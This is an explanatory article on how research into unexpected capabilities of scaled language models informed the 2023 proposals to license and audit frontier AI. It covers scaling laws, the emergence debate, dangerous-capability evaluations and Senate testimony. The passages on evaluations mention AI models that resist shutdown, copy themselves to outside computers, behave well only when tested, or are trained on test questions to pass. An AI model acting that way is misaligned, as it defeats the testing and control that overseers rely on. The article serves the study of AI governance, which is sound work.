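# The unexpected-capabilities problem in the 2023 proposals to license and regulate frontier AI

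## Why large AI models surprised their makers, and how regulators usually work

In 2023 several groups of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes proposed special rules for the most capable AI models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. One of their examples was a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might fail: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly. The remedies they considered included requiring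 a government licence to release such a model, and possibly to train one.

The claim that a company could build a product without knowing what it can do rested on research, most of it from 2020 to 2022, into how language models change as developers make them larger.

### Foundation models and training computation

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts a missing word, or the next one, in an enormous collection of text. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Someone then adapts the general model to a particular job, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by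 describing the job in a prompt.

Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" to convey that such a model is unfinished, a common base for many products. Any flaw in the base can pass to everything built on it. They also stressed that people directly design very little of a foundation model's behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could take up a new task from a description in its prompt, an ability that nobody had specifically trained it to have or anticipated.

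Training computation is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for estimating it. For every token of training text (a word or part of a word), a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is roughly 6 × N × D. The usual figure for GPT-3 is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which by this rule implies about 300 billion tokens. Because developers plan the amount of computation before a training run begins, several of the 2023 proposals used it to decide which models a rule should cover.

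### Smooth averages, uneven skills

The standard measure of a language model's error is its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln(p) is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.3 when p is one tenth.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell according to a power law. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, provided the model had enough data. Ten times the computation, used efficiently, cut it by about 11 percent. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is the scale, L∞ is the floor that the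 loss cannot go below at any scale, and α is a small positive number. It treats the formula as a local empirical model because the slope varies between experimental settings.

So a developer could predict fairly well how much a larger budget would improve the loss, but it was much harder to predict what the model would get better at. The loss is an average over all the text, and arithmetic, for instance, makes up very little of ordinary writing, so a model could learn to add without noticeably changing the average. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day.

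The way people score tasks adds to the effect. Suppose an answer has four digits and earns credit only if all four are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.95, and the digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer goes from under 1 percent to 13 percent to 81 percent. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model places on the wrong options. A model can place more probability on the right answer and still choose a wrong one, if the probability it places on that one has also risen.

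### The evidence of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues, all at the AI company Anthropic, drew mainly on results that other developers had already published, and added some small experiments. Their clearest case was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. The pattern was similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25 percent. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with under 6 billion parameters stayed below 30 percent, and the full version, with 280 billion, reached 60 percent.

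These are large changes, but the models compared are far apart in size. The two larger GPT-3 models differ by a factor of more than thirteen, so a steep but steady improvement between them would look the same as a jump.

The paper also described surprises that come after training. People can type anything into a language model, so some of its abilities stay hidden until somebody happens to ask for them, and this problem tends to get worse as models grow. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic.

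*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named and defined the phenomenon. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper surveyed published scores for several families of models and plotted them against training computation to find tasks on which performance stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. In most of the tests, the model was given a few worked examples in its prompt and had no further training. A selection from the paper's list shows how widely the scales varied.

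| Ability | Model family | Training computation (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Math word problems, with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA (Google) | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
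| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Judging a word's meaning in context (Word in Context) | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The computation in the last row is nearly 30,000 times that in the first. The figures mark the point where scores begin to rise, which can be well short of competence. For three-digit addition, that point is 13 billion parameters, where Ganguli and colleagues reported a score of 8 percent.

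Word in Context is the most instructive case because experts misdiagnosed why a model failed at it. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the task, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be at fault and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computation.

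The evidence for unpredictability was indirect, because Wei and colleagues inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not test forecasts recorded in advance. They also acknowledged that the thresholds could move. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had not, although it was smaller and trained with less computation. Following written instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss had been improving even while the headline score stayed flat, but Wei and colleagues replied that this did not let anyone predict where the score would rise sharply. Critics later argued that emergence is an artefact of measurement, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the later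 research, still devotes a section to whether such abilities really exist.

None of these abilities was dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues called their own examples "relatively anodyne" and warned that harmful ones might appear in the same way, which was a reasonable but unproven inference in 2022.

### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, describes predictions the company made about GPT-4 while the model was still in training. OpenAI fitted a power law to the results of smaller, similarly built models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The power law very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code.

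OpenAI then tried to forecast an actual skill, using HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was again very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

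The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when a model never succeeds, so OpenAI applied it only to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Repeated sampling can reveal a weak ability that an ordinary score would show as zero, which reduces the range of abilities that can come as a surprise. But the method can't predict an ability that the small models lack altogether.

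The report acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict," giving the example of a test called Hindsight Neglect. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model taking this test has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples it sees, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. The test question then describes a bet whose outcome went against the odds, and a model that has learned to judge by outcomes gets it wrong. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

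OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score on the bar exam. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. So by mid-2023, a leading developer could predict the average error of its next model and some of its coding ability, but it had no general method for predicting a new skill.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

Regulators usually start with what a product is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and sets stricter conditions for those that carry more risk. New York City makes employers responsible for audits of the AI tools they use in hiring. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of a rule that applies to the user of a system. Under use-based rules like these, the same foundation model could be subject to different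 requirements in a hospital and a recruitment office, and to none in a home.

A model-based rule applies to the model itself, however it is used, so it falls on the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarises the usual arguments: supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules want to concentrate the burden on developers and leave users alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules can hurt developers anyway, because compliance costs for users can discourage adoption, and that model-based rules tied to technical properties can quickly go out of date. They would rather regulate the large companies that build the models.

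Research on unexpected abilities is directly relevant to this choice. A rule about hiring binds employers, but it does nothing about a criminal who discovers that a general-purpose chatbot can help with something no regulator had listed. Anderljung and colleagues cited this gap to argue for rules that start with the developer.

Legal controls also differ in when they act. A court that awards damages acts after somebody has been harmed. An authority that fines a company for breaking a safety rule acts after the breach, ideally before any harm. A drug regulator acts earlier still, because a company may not sell a new medicine until it has been properly tested. Many systems combine these approaches. The FDA requires approval before sale for some higher-risk devices, and requires every registered manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions afterwards. Acting early delays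 harmless products along with harmful ones. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve early action for models whose harms could be too serious to remedy adequately afterwards.

### Five regulatory tools

Disclosure is a duty to give information to the public, as a listed company does when it publishes its accounts. Registration is a duty to give specified information to the government without waiting for its permission, as a car owner does when filing a name and address with the vehicle authority. In an audit, an outsider checks an organisation against a set standard, as an accountant does with a company's books. In supervision, a standing authority monitors an industry and can demand information, inspect and punish, as food inspectors do with restaurants. A licence is permission that a person or company must get before doing something, such as driving a car.

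Guha and colleagues point out that in practice regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, and that some schemes called registration work like licences. A disclosure duty can also work like a licence if only a few companies can afford to comply.

The tools also differ in how much a government has to know before it can use them. Guha and colleagues note that an agency can require disclosure of whatever is relevant without understanding the finer points of the technology. Registration can lay the groundwork for rules that haven't been written yet. Hadfield (2026), who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, treats it this way in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, as part of the legal machinery a state needs to make and apply rules. Licensing requires the most knowledge. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the research by Guha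 and colleagues, says that a licensing scheme needs a dedicated agency, along with clear criteria for who is eligible or standards for evaluating a product before it reaches the market. Setting these up would take months, if not years. Evaluation standards for dangerous capabilities were the weak point in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the field still had no robust and comprehensive set of tests.

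## May 2023: tests for dangerous capabilities and the first calls for a licensing agency

Two months after GPT-4's release, research on unexpected abilities was being used to argue for policy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that if developers cannot foresee what a new model will be able to do, they have to test it for dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and Microsoft endorsed the request. Supporters of testing and licensing did not all give the same reason.

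### The case for testing

Shevlane et al. cited scaling research by Ganguli et al. and Wei et al. for their premise that general-purpose models tend to show new capabilities that their makers did not foresee, including harmful ones that nobody intended. A company could therefore train a model that is good at deception, hacking or weapons design without trying to. The argument extrapolated from harmless abilities, but it requires only that a dangerous skill might arrive as unexpectedly as three-digit addition did. Shevlane et al. were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which are severe enough that even a small chance of them is a good reason to test for dangerous skills.

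A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to do it, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them exploiting software flaws, manipulating people, helping to build weapons and "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself to outside computers. They proposed that developers should assume that someone will misuse the model or that it will misbehave, and treat it as highly dangerous, whatever its intended use, if its capabilities would then be enough for extreme harm. The draft EU AI Act at the time singled out high-risk applications, and they objected that a sufficiently dangerous model could do harm even in a setting that looked safe.

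A few such tests already existed. Before GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were released more widely, the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested their ability to self-proliferate. OpenAI had tested GPT-4's skill in cybersecurity operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word.

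### From small models to continuous review

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a workflow that begins before training. The developer first looks for early signs of trouble by testing weaker models, which can be earlier products or small experimental models built in preparation for the main run. The developer also tries to forecast how the planned model will perform, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding ability, and looks for areas where models behave worse as they are scaled up. The results go into a risk assessment, which informs the decision whether to train the planned model.

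Once training has begun, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, the developer can pause the run, look for the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. The paper advises companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, so they remain free to stop. It suggests that in a mature system of governance, a risky training run could need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

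Before release, the developer combines its own tests with outside evaluations. Its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it, external researchers can explore it through an online interface, and independent auditors can judge whether it is safe to release. The resulting assessment covers whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Since good testing takes time, industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for it. Shevlane and colleagues thought some models might need the same checks before a company used them internally, because a coding assistant, for example, could introduce subtle flaws into the company's software.

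Testing continues after release because users find new applications and new ways of prompting, and the developer may retrain the model or connect it to new tools. The developer begins with a small release, watches what happens and designs new tests based on what it observes. It can restrict or withdraw the model at any time.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to support responsible training, responsible deployment, transparency and security. For transparency, developers would report alarming results to one another and to regulators, share their risk assessments before release, publish scientific findings and demonstrate dangerous capabilities to policymakers. A regulator could use the reports to keep a list of banned or high-risk training methods. For security, developers would protect a risky model from outside attackers and disloyal employees. They would also protect their own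 systems from the model by controlling its network access and preparing to disable it quickly.

Shevlane and colleagues asked policymakers to track dangerous capabilities at the frontier, invest in outside testing, and require external audits of both highly capable general-purpose models and developers' own risk assessments. They also wanted regulation to make clear that companies may not deploy models that pose extreme risks. Their proposals did not include a licensing agency, but a ban on releasing any model that fails a compulsory audit would come close to a deployment licence. They acknowledged that there were too few auditors to do this work.

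### What the tests can miss

The paper lists emergence, which motivated the tests, as one of the tests' limitations. The problem is most serious at the start of the workflow, when developers test smaller models to forecast what a larger one can do. If a skill appears only at large scale, those tests will not reveal it, and the developer will decide to train the larger model based on a wrong forecast.

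Tests on the finished model avoid this problem because they measure the model directly. But a model can have an ability that nobody has yet learned to bring out, which Shevlane and colleagues call a capability overhang. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step, so tests at its release would have underestimated it.

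Unknown threat models (routes to harm that nobody has thought of) are a problem at every stage because nobody can write tests for them. A model that detects a test might also behave well only during the test. Some risks depend on things outside the model, such as tools that another company releases a year later.

A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore much more informative than one that finds nothing. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, the tester knows it has that ability, but if it fails to help, the tester knows only that those attempts did not bring the ability out. Shevlane and colleagues recommended trying hard to expose hidden abilities through clever prompts and fine-tuning, and studying a model's inner workings as well as its answers. They still called testing necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in the results could lead companies to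 release risky models.

If the tests were compulsory, a company might also train its model on the test questions to pass. The paper compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and suggested that auditors keep some of their tests private.

Unexpected capabilities are a good reason to test a model, but they also make a passing result less reliable. Review after release is therefore more important, and it is most useful while the developer can still withdraw the model.

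### The Senate hearing of 16 May

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing the AI of the time. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities." The official record of the hearing is the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

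Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman gave a fuller plan. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild." Independent experts would check that each model met the standards.

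These were much the same tests that Shevlane and colleagues wanted, but Altman gave a different reason for the licence. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast tool. Altman answered that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do at the time. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. He thought governments should treat it as seriously as other very powerful technologies. This argument would hold even if developers could predict every skill of their next model.

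Altman discussed surprises in other contexts. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about a six-month pause in development, Altman said he expected that developers would at times find something they did not understand and would need to stop, but that this had not happened yet. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman conceded that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its technology. He attributed this largely to people directing the systems, and concluded that companies should release models gradually and learn from how people use them. He did not present this uncertainty as grounds for a licence. He also requested less in writing than at the hearing, since he called for "licensing or registration requirements".

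Marcus emphasized unpredictability more. OpenAI had recently released plugins for ChatGPT, and within weeks other programmers had built Auto-GPT, a system that could use the internet and write source code with little human help. Marcus said the consequences for security could be drastic and hard to predict. He wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release, and an agency that would monitor products afterwards and could recall them. His example supports recalls better than it supports the review, because a reviewer of the plugins would have had to guess what other programmers would build with them.

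Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think the technology needed its own agency, although some tools might need a licence. Later, in answer to Senator Cory Booker, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, was sceptical. He told the witnesses that if an agency lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them." Marcus added that big companies might capture the regulator and use its rules to keep small competitors out. Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders.

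### OpenAI and Microsoft on licensing

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an international version of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which concerns systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed that an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computation, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting some of its requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

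"Governance of superintelligence" also based its case for regulation on capability itself. It compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and argued against waiting for harm before acting, because the technology might threaten human existence. It considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies, and said that models below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits.

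This exemption works only if someone can tell which models fall below the threshold, so unexpected capabilities matter here too, although the authors did not mention them. A developer that cannot foresee a model's skills cannot say before training whether the model will cross a capability threshold, but it can say how much computation it plans to use. At the hearing, Altman had told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on computation would be the easiest to apply. He preferred one based on capabilities, such as influencing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, because he thought it would be more accurate.

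Microsoft's proposal, published on 25 May, used unexpected capabilities to argue for regulation. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023), the company's vice chair and president, wrote that larger models had shown some capabilities that Microsoft and others "did not predict ahead of time" and could not observe at a smaller scale. Even after rigorous testing, he said, the company had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only through a controlled release to users. Smith gave no examples in this passage, so readers cannot judge how large the surprises were. He also argued that society should not rely on developers' self-restraint, because some would underestimate the dangers and others would use AI as a weapon. He endorsed Altman's call for licences and supported a new regulator to issue them.

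Smith's conditions for a licence resemble the workflow of Shevlane and colleagues. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks while looking for "dangerous or breakthrough capabilities", have internal and external experts test the model, and monitor it after release. Smith proposed starting with a threshold based on computation, which he considered imperfect, and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities.

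He also wanted licences for the data centres used to build and run these models. Because the most capable models need enormous computing facilities, a government could enforce its rules at those facilities. Operators would have to meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity, and might have to report any computing job large enough to be a major training run. Microsoft had an obvious stake in the design of such a scheme, since it had built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4.

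### What 51 experts agreed on

Just before the hearing, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. The centre invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

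| AGI companies should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 |
| Keep evaluating models after deployment | 1.7 |
| Pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs in advance with a state body | 1.1 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |
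| Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |

All but one of the respondents (98 percent) agreed somewhat or strongly with each of the first three practices. Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their expertise in AGI safety and governance rather than at random, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Two members of the survey team, Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, so the survey is not independent support for that paper.

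The wording probably raised the scores too. People can easily agree that companies should commission audits when the statement doesn't say who does the auditing or what happens if a model fails. Schuett and colleagues suspected this, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons. The figures show that testing and auditing had wide support in a small field whose members often worked together, but not what AI researchers in general thought or whether testing works.

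The differences between the ratings are more informative than the high scores, because largely the same people rated each statement. Support was lower for statements that involved the government, even though registration and notification are much milder than a licence. Schuett and colleagues guessed that respondents were unsure which state body the registration statement referred to. Respondents from AGI companies gave an average rating of 0.5 to notifying a state body before deployment, compared with 1.5 in academia and 1.0 in civil society. With groups this small, the gap was not statistically significant.

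## The three problems set out in July 2023

Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation* on 6 July 2023, seven weeks after the Senate hearing at which Altman had asked for licences, mainly because future AI would be so powerful. The paper started instead from the difficulty of knowing what a model can do, and added two other problems: it is hard to keep a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly.

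Eight of the authors listed an AI company or its research lab as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came from universities, a law firm, and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution. Some authors wrote large parts of the paper, while others gave detailed comments or took part in a workshop on a draft. According to a notice on the title page, the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers had not endorsed the paper.

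The paper is not a statement of OpenAI's or Microsoft's policy, and its authors did not agree on everything. Some wanted to define frontier AI as any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities, whether or not those capabilities seemed dangerous. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect the company authors of bias, and called this suspicion "healthy".

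Anderljung and colleagues thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on the scale the group had in mind. They did not think any model available in mid-2023 was that dangerous.

### Predicting abilities before training

The paper describes dangerous capabilities as arising "unpredictably and undetected", which combines two claims. The first is that nobody can reliably say before a training run which abilities the finished model will have. The second is that the developer can still miss some of those abilities when it tests the finished model. The first problem can occur without the second. A developer that forecast badly but tested perfectly would discover the unexpected abilities in the laboratory, before they harmed the public.

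Anderljung and colleagues based the forecasting claim mainly on a chart of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues. Their examples were modular arithmetic (which wraps round, like the hours on a clock), unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The chart also shows that results from one family of models reveal little about another. GPT-3's scores on a test of basic arithmetic began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training computation, while those of Google's LaMDA did so at about 10²³, five times as much.

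*Frontier AI Regulation* also pointed out that language models had improved faster than forecasters expected, notably on the MMLU exam. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes forecasting competitions run by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, participants greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later. Their forecasts the following year were much more accurate.

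These competitions are a more direct test than the chart, because people recorded their predictions in advance. But the participants also had to guess how much computation developers would buy and which new methods they would invent. Their errors are therefore weaker evidence of whether a developer can predict the abilities of a model it has already planned. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that there was no rigorous method for telling before training whether a model would have dangerous capabilities.

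### Finding abilities after training

A developer cannot test a foundation model for everything, and a test that finds nothing proves little, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned. The problem grows with the number of users. Suppose a behaviour appears in one conversation out of 10,000. A hundred random tests have a 99 percent chance of missing it, but a million users having one conversation each would see it about a hundred times. According to *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, ChatGPT gained its first million users within five days. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. Testers can do better than chance by looking for a particular ability, but only if they have thought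 of it.

One of the paper's examples is a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction. This was a fault rather than a skill, so it is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. Post-deployment enhancements, which make a model more capable after its release, are stronger evidence. Anderljung and colleagues listed five techniques for making them.

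| Technique | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further on data for a particular task | A model trained on labelled examples of propaganda gets better at detecting it |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The user tells the model to work through a problem in steps | Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question |
| External tools | The model uses other software while answering | A model with a calculator and a search engine does much better than the model alone |
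| Automated prompt engineering | A language model writes and compares prompts | Shown sample inputs and outputs, a model proposes the instruction that might have produced them |
| Foundation model programs | Programmers build the model into more complex software | LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models |

Of the five, only fine-tuning has to change the model's parameters. Users can often apply the other four over the internet, without their own copy of the model. A developer that tests only the bare model can therefore underestimate what people will soon do with it.

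The list includes both abilities that were arguably hidden at release, such as GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, and abilities that someone added later, such as using a new tool. More thorough testing helps with hidden abilities, but abilities added later require new tests after release. Like Shevlane and colleagues, Anderljung and colleagues warned that a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

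The claim about testing is better supported than the claim about forecasting. It rests on documented cases in which people got more out of a released model than its makers expected, although none of these cases involved severe danger.

### The dispute over sudden gains

The best-known objection to the forecasting claim came out in April 2023, more than two months before the paper. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

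They started with a simple model in which the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N rises, following (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly p^L. If the researcher counts the wrong tokens instead, the average is roughly L × (1 − p). As p rises, the chance of getting a five-token answer right stays low at first and then climbs steeply, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

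| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The table also shows how a small test can miss a weak ability. The model in the top row gets about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so it would probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions.

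Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers earned credit, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump as model size increased. They then rescored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and the improvement became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance at giving exact answers.

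They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. More than 92 percent of those abilities appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade for LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose. Image-recognition networks improved smoothly at reading single handwritten digits, but seemed to gain the skill suddenly when a set of digits counted only if the network read every one correctly.

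In 2022, Wei and colleagues warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answered this argument by showing that multiple-choice grading can also hide gradual progress, because a model's probabilities may improve for a long time before its choice changes.

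Schaeffer and colleagues said only that some of the published examples of emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, not that language models cannot have such abilities. They could not query Gopher or PaLM because those models were private. Others drew larger conclusions. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) said that readers need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming." According to the CSET explainer, the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the research on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis."

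Anderljung and colleagues argued in an appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People care how often a self-driving car crashes, and whether the answer to a mathematics problem is exactly right. A smoother measure could still be useful if it predicted the all-or-nothing one, but they objected that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure to choose. If a model has to divide 84 by 12, the answer 8 is numerically close to the correct answer, 7. The answer 1,008 is far away, but it takes only one mistake, multiplying instead of dividing. A forecaster's predictions could differ greatly depending on which answer counts as nearly right.

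They drew on *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper. Wei agreed that a smooth measure that predicted exact scores would be very significant, but he had seen no substantial evidence of one. Performance on some tasks also changed abruptly under smoother measures. When models converted text from the phonetic alphabet, even their loss had a sharp bend, and on another task several measures that gave partial credit rose abruptly at the same scale.

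Wei's point about evidence was a little too strong, given that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's coding ability. But those forecasts covered only problems that OpenAI's small models sometimes solved. Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth measures after other researchers had reported the jumps. Quanta Magazine (2024) quoted the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who said that the abilities were "still unpredictable" in the sense that the mirage paper did not explain which measures would jump, or when.

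Dangerous capabilities are especially hard to break into small steps. The CSET explainer describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, to test whether the model helped. It is not obvious what smooth measure of smaller models would predict the result of such an experiment.

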